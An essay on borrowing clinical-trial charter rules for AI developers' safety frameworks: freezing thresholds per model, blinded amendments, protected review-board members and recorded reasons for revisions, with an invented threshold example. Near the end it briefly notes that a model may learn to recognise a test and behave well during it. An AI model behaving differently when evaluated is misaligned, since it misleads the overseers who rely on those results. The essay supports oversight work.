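Making a company liable only for breaking its own promises gives it an incentive to promise less. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have applied whatever a developer had promised, so a vague framework would have been little defence. The EU rules also reduce this incentive. A signatory must set measurable tiers and justify them, and the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks applies even to a company that has promised nothing.

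## Which trial charter rules could work for AI developers

The new laws on AI safety frameworks rarely make a developer wait before a change takes effect. Good clinical trials have stricter rules. The charter is settled before the results are known, amendments are made blind to the results, membership stays stable, and reasons are given in writing. AI developers could adopt most of these rules if they applied them to one model at a time. Blinding would be difficult, though, and giving a company's own safety body an end date would do more harm than good.

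### The objection that AI development never ends

The main argument against copying trial charters has four premises:

1. A trial tests one treatment, while a developer keeps changing its model.
2. A trial's designers can write down its question beforehand, while nobody can list every dangerous thing a new model might do.
3. A trial's measures stay valid, while tests of AI models go out of date.
4. A trial ends, so its rules bind for a known period, while AI development goes on indefinitely.

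The conclusion is that a developer must be free to revise its rules whenever it learns something new.

The changing model is the least serious difference from trials, because a developer can apply the same threshold to every version it tests. Trials also face unknown dangers, which is why the BRAIN committee worked without formal stopping guidelines. A developer can likewise set thresholds for known dangers and let a review body stop a release for any other reason.

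The premise about tests is much stronger. A hacking test gets easier once models have trained on the answers, whereas the definition of a heart attack stays the same throughout a clinical trial. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different audit findings lose their value. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards, while findings about who makes decisions and who can overrule them last longest. Developers therefore need to replace their tests often, but a committee's quorum and its power to stop a release don't go out of date when a new model appears.

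The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, which show that a developer must be able to revise its rules but not that the revision has to cover the model whose score prompted it.

### Freezing the rules for one model

Before it first tests a new model for dangerous abilities, a developer could set its tests, its thresholds and the safeguards each threshold requires, and name the people who decide. These choices would stay in force until it decided whether to release that model. It could write new rules at any time, but they would apply only from the next model on.

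This addresses the worry about endless development because the freeze would be short. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a bad rule would last around four months, while a trial charter can bind for years.

Researchers have already set rules in advance for a future model on a small scale. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, in which people try many analyses and report the one that gives the result they want. The team tried its protocol on 14 existing models, then publicly registered the datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, before the next models existed. It later ran the same protocol on six new models, but treated only the first as a proper test of what it had registered. The study shows that setting rules in advance is practical, but it is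 weaker evidence that a company would accept this, because the researchers had no product to delay.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a government version, in which a regulator must approve each training run. The developer predicts the model's abilities in advance, and the regulator compares those predictions with test results during training. If a result falls outside the agreed range, the developer must revise its estimates for the rest of the run.

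The proposal closest to trial practice is probably the one in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Each developer would publish, in advance, which reviews it must complete before its next major step, such as training or releasing another model. An outside supervisor would check that the developer had completed them and publish any override. The idea comes from the registration of medical trials, not from monitoring committees. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in its adoption.

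Freezing the rules for each model has two weaknesses. First, a developer could train a model for another week, call the result a new model and apply looser rules to it. To prevent this, the old rules should cover everything built from the same base model. Second, a revision between models isn't blind, because management can roughly predict the next model's score. If the last model scored 55% and each new one gains about ten points, the next will probably cross a threshold of 60% but not one of 70%.

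### An invented example: a 50% threshold and a 55% score

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. Its new model scores 55%, and the safeguards would take eight weeks to build. Management says the threshold should have been 60% all along, which would let it release the model today. An outside reviewer would need two weeks to judge this claim, and the developer could work on the safeguards in the meantime.

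Suppose also that management has an even chance of being right, and that the reviewer is right four times out of five.

| Rule | If 50% was the right threshold | If 60% was the right threshold | Chance of an unsafe release | Average unnecessary delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | Unsafe release today | Safe release today | 50% | None |
| Revision for the next model only | Release with safeguards after 8 weeks | The same, but the 8 weeks were unnecessary | 0% | 4 weeks |
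| Revision with outside approval | Reviewer should refuse; release with safeguards after 8 weeks | Reviewer should approve; release after 2 weeks | 10% | 1.6 weeks |

The last row allows for the reviewer's mistakes. If 50% was right, the chance that a wrong answer lets an unsafe model out is ½ × 0.2 = 10%. If 60% was right, the average delay is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 weeks, and half of that is 1.6 weeks.

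Compared with outside approval, the freeze adds an average of 2.4 weeks of delay and removes a 10% chance of an unsafe release. It is therefore the better rule if an unsafe release would be worse than 24 weeks of delay (2.4 ÷ 0.1), as it surely would be for a threshold meant to prevent mass deaths. If management were right nine times out of ten, the break-even point would rise to 216 weeks, or about four years. So the case for outside approval is stronger when a company's managers have a good record, or when the threshold is meant to prevent a milder harm.

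If the old threshold was wrong, the freeze wastes eight weeks, which will hurt a company with a close competitor. But the company loses this time only once, because the better threshold applies from the next model on.

The freeze doesn't help much if the old threshold was right and the new one takes effect without review, because the next model might score 58% and be released without the safeguards. The two rules work best together: the developer keeps the old threshold for the current model and needs outside approval before applying the new one to later models. The reviewer would then have months to study the change instead of two weeks.

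The old threshold could also be too high. If the developer discovers that models become dangerous at 40%, it should not have to wait for the next model before lowering the threshold. Stricter rules should take effect at once and only looser ones should wait, much as a trial committee needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for the same imbalance in studies of whether AI helps people do harm, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm.

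Some changes tighten a rule in one way and loosen it in another. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, counts every such change as a weakening. A company could do the same and delay mixed changes.

### Amendments by people who don't know the score

Blinding is the trial rule that fits AI developers worst, because almost everyone involved may know a model's scores. A developer can still blind some smaller decisions.

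In the invented example, management might say the test was faulty, not the threshold. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the answers to 15 of them are on the internet. The model got all 15 right, along with 40 of the other 85. Without the leaked questions, its score is 40 out of 85, or 47%, which is below the original threshold. This is a fair correction if the person who chose the 15 questions had not seen the model's answers. Someone who had seen the answers could look for an excuse to drop 15 questions the model got right.

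*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a real case of careful amendment. On 6 March 2026, a research team registered forecasts of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use. It then improved its method and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but before looking at the data for checking them. After seeing the data, it found and corrected an error in its registered figures. An appendix gives the original, revised and corrected results side by side and labels the last set as not blind. A developer that finds a genuine mistake in a test could do the same, so that readers can see both the 55% and the 47%.

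*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Its researchers hid some information from their graders by removing traces of the software around the model before the graders scored its answers. A developer could similarly keep graders from knowing whether an answer came from the model it wants to release.

None of this keeps the chief executive from seeing the model's scores, so the better rule to copy is the FDA's practice of asking for any interim results the sponsor has already seen. Whoever approves the threshold change from 50% to 60% should know that the model scored 55% and which managers had seen that score when they proposed the change.

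### Who could approve a change

The outside reviewer in the example doesn't exist yet, but several proposals describe bodies that could fill that role. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of planned studies and have independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. The proposal is about research, but an institute could hold a developer's thresholds in the same way, keeping a dated copy even if parts of the text were too sensitive to publish.

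Evaluators who work inside a company would know more about how it got its results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them the same access as comparable employees, on terms that both sides agree in advance. This access would be continuous because models change so quickly. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. These evaluators could judge a proposed threshold well, but they would need an additional power to refuse it.

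Requiring outside approval for every small edit would waste time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty between governments, avoids this with two procedures. Weakening its central provisions would require a consensus of its executive council, while technical details could be changed quickly and reviewed more slowly afterwards. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has an easier procedure for technical changes. A company could use the quick procedure for new test questions and the stricter one for changes to thresholds, membership and the power to stop a release.

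Replacing a test can change how strict a threshold is, even if the number stays the same. If the last model scored 50% on the old test but only 35% on its replacement, keeping the threshold at 50% would make the rule much looser. The developer should run both tests on an older model and adjust the threshold before testing the new model.

### Appointing and removing members

Members of a trial committee serve for one study, but it would be a mistake to appoint members of an AI review body for a single model, because the company could then choose new members every few months. At one model every 110 days, a three-year term would cover about ten models.

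Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give the most detailed published advice on membership. They suggest that a special committee choose the first members and the board choose later ones, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. They also suggest that removing a member require more than an ordinary majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that members never be removed for their decisions on the substance of a case. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram and whose members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

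The independent body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would have similar protection. Its five to seven members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No company under review would have a seat or provide more than a fifth of the money. However, the body would only judge what companies say about who controls their models. It would not test models or block releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor who could stop a release to have a contract that prevents the company from dismissing that person.

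Proposals for internal audit are less specific. An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors, not to management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence such teams, but he doesn't propose a rule on who may appoint or dismiss the chief auditor. Gomez and colleagues would have the chief auditor take charge of the team's charter and propose a yearly plan for the board to approve, with updates during the year. Such a plan is a sensible way to keep the tests current without changing the team's powers.

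Protecting individual members is not much use if the company can abolish the whole body. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after staff protested against some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at the Taser maker Axon resigned in 2022 because the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues note that management or the directors can disband an internal board at any time, and they think an outside board with a contract would be more secure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which proposes a board to oversee how companies use their own unreleased models, says even an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

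Schuett and colleagues suggest no rule for amending the board's charter, so a company that can't dismiss a member for blocking a release might still be able to take away the board's power to block releases.

### Reasons and end dates

Recording reasons is the easiest trial rule to adopt, and developers already publish some of theirs. But Zhu found that these explanations omit many changes. He traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. In the eight revisions that came with any explanation, readers could not have identified 64% of the material changes from the explanation, and 30% weren't mentioned even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Explanations missed 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. When Google dropped its "2x" figure for AI research, for example, it announced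 that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

These figures are rough because Zhu made the final decisions himself, and all the independent checks came from AI models, whose ratings often differed from his on whether an explanation was specific enough. But the overall pattern held when other models did the coding.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, since a marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information. Developers should also record which test results the people who approved each change had seen.

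An end date is harder to copy. The nearest equivalent to the end of a trial's follow-up is the day the developer withdraws a model, since people may find new ways to misuse it until then. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw every copy, so the safety body's duty has no natural end.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would dissolve their independent body if no company or investment fund had taken part after two years. That is reasonable for a new voluntary organisation with nothing to do, but an automatic end date would let a company's management close its own review body by doing nothing. A company's review body should continue until the company publicly decides to end it and names who will take over each of its duties.

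### What rigid rules would cost

Keeping an outdated test can be dangerous as well as wasteful. If the model has learned to recognise the test and behave well during it, a good result may falsely reassure people. A freeze should therefore stop a developer from dropping an old test because the model did badly on it, but never from adding a test or acting on its results.

Secure terms would also protect bad members. A reviewer might lack the technical knowledge for newer models, or become too friendly with management, without breaking any code of conduct. Three-year terms limit the damage, and staggering them would let the body bring in new expertise every year. If only the other members could remove someone, a complacent majority could get rid of a critic, so it is also worth requiring a special reason for removal.

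The most serious drawback is that a freeze, like SB 53's penalties, might lead companies to write weaker rules initially. A developer that knows it can't raise a 50% threshold after a bad result may start at 80%, or promise only to act on "significant" risks. Outside approval would have to cover the first version of the rules as well as later changes, or the freeze would mostly protect lenient thresholds. But freedom to revise hasn't produced precise rules either. Zhu found that developers, who could revise their rules whenever they liked, repeatedly removed the numbers from their thresholds.

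If only one company froze its rules, it would face delays that its competitors avoided. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up, as many treaties do. Until then, a developer could still publish its rules before testing each model and publicly explain any decision to depart from them.
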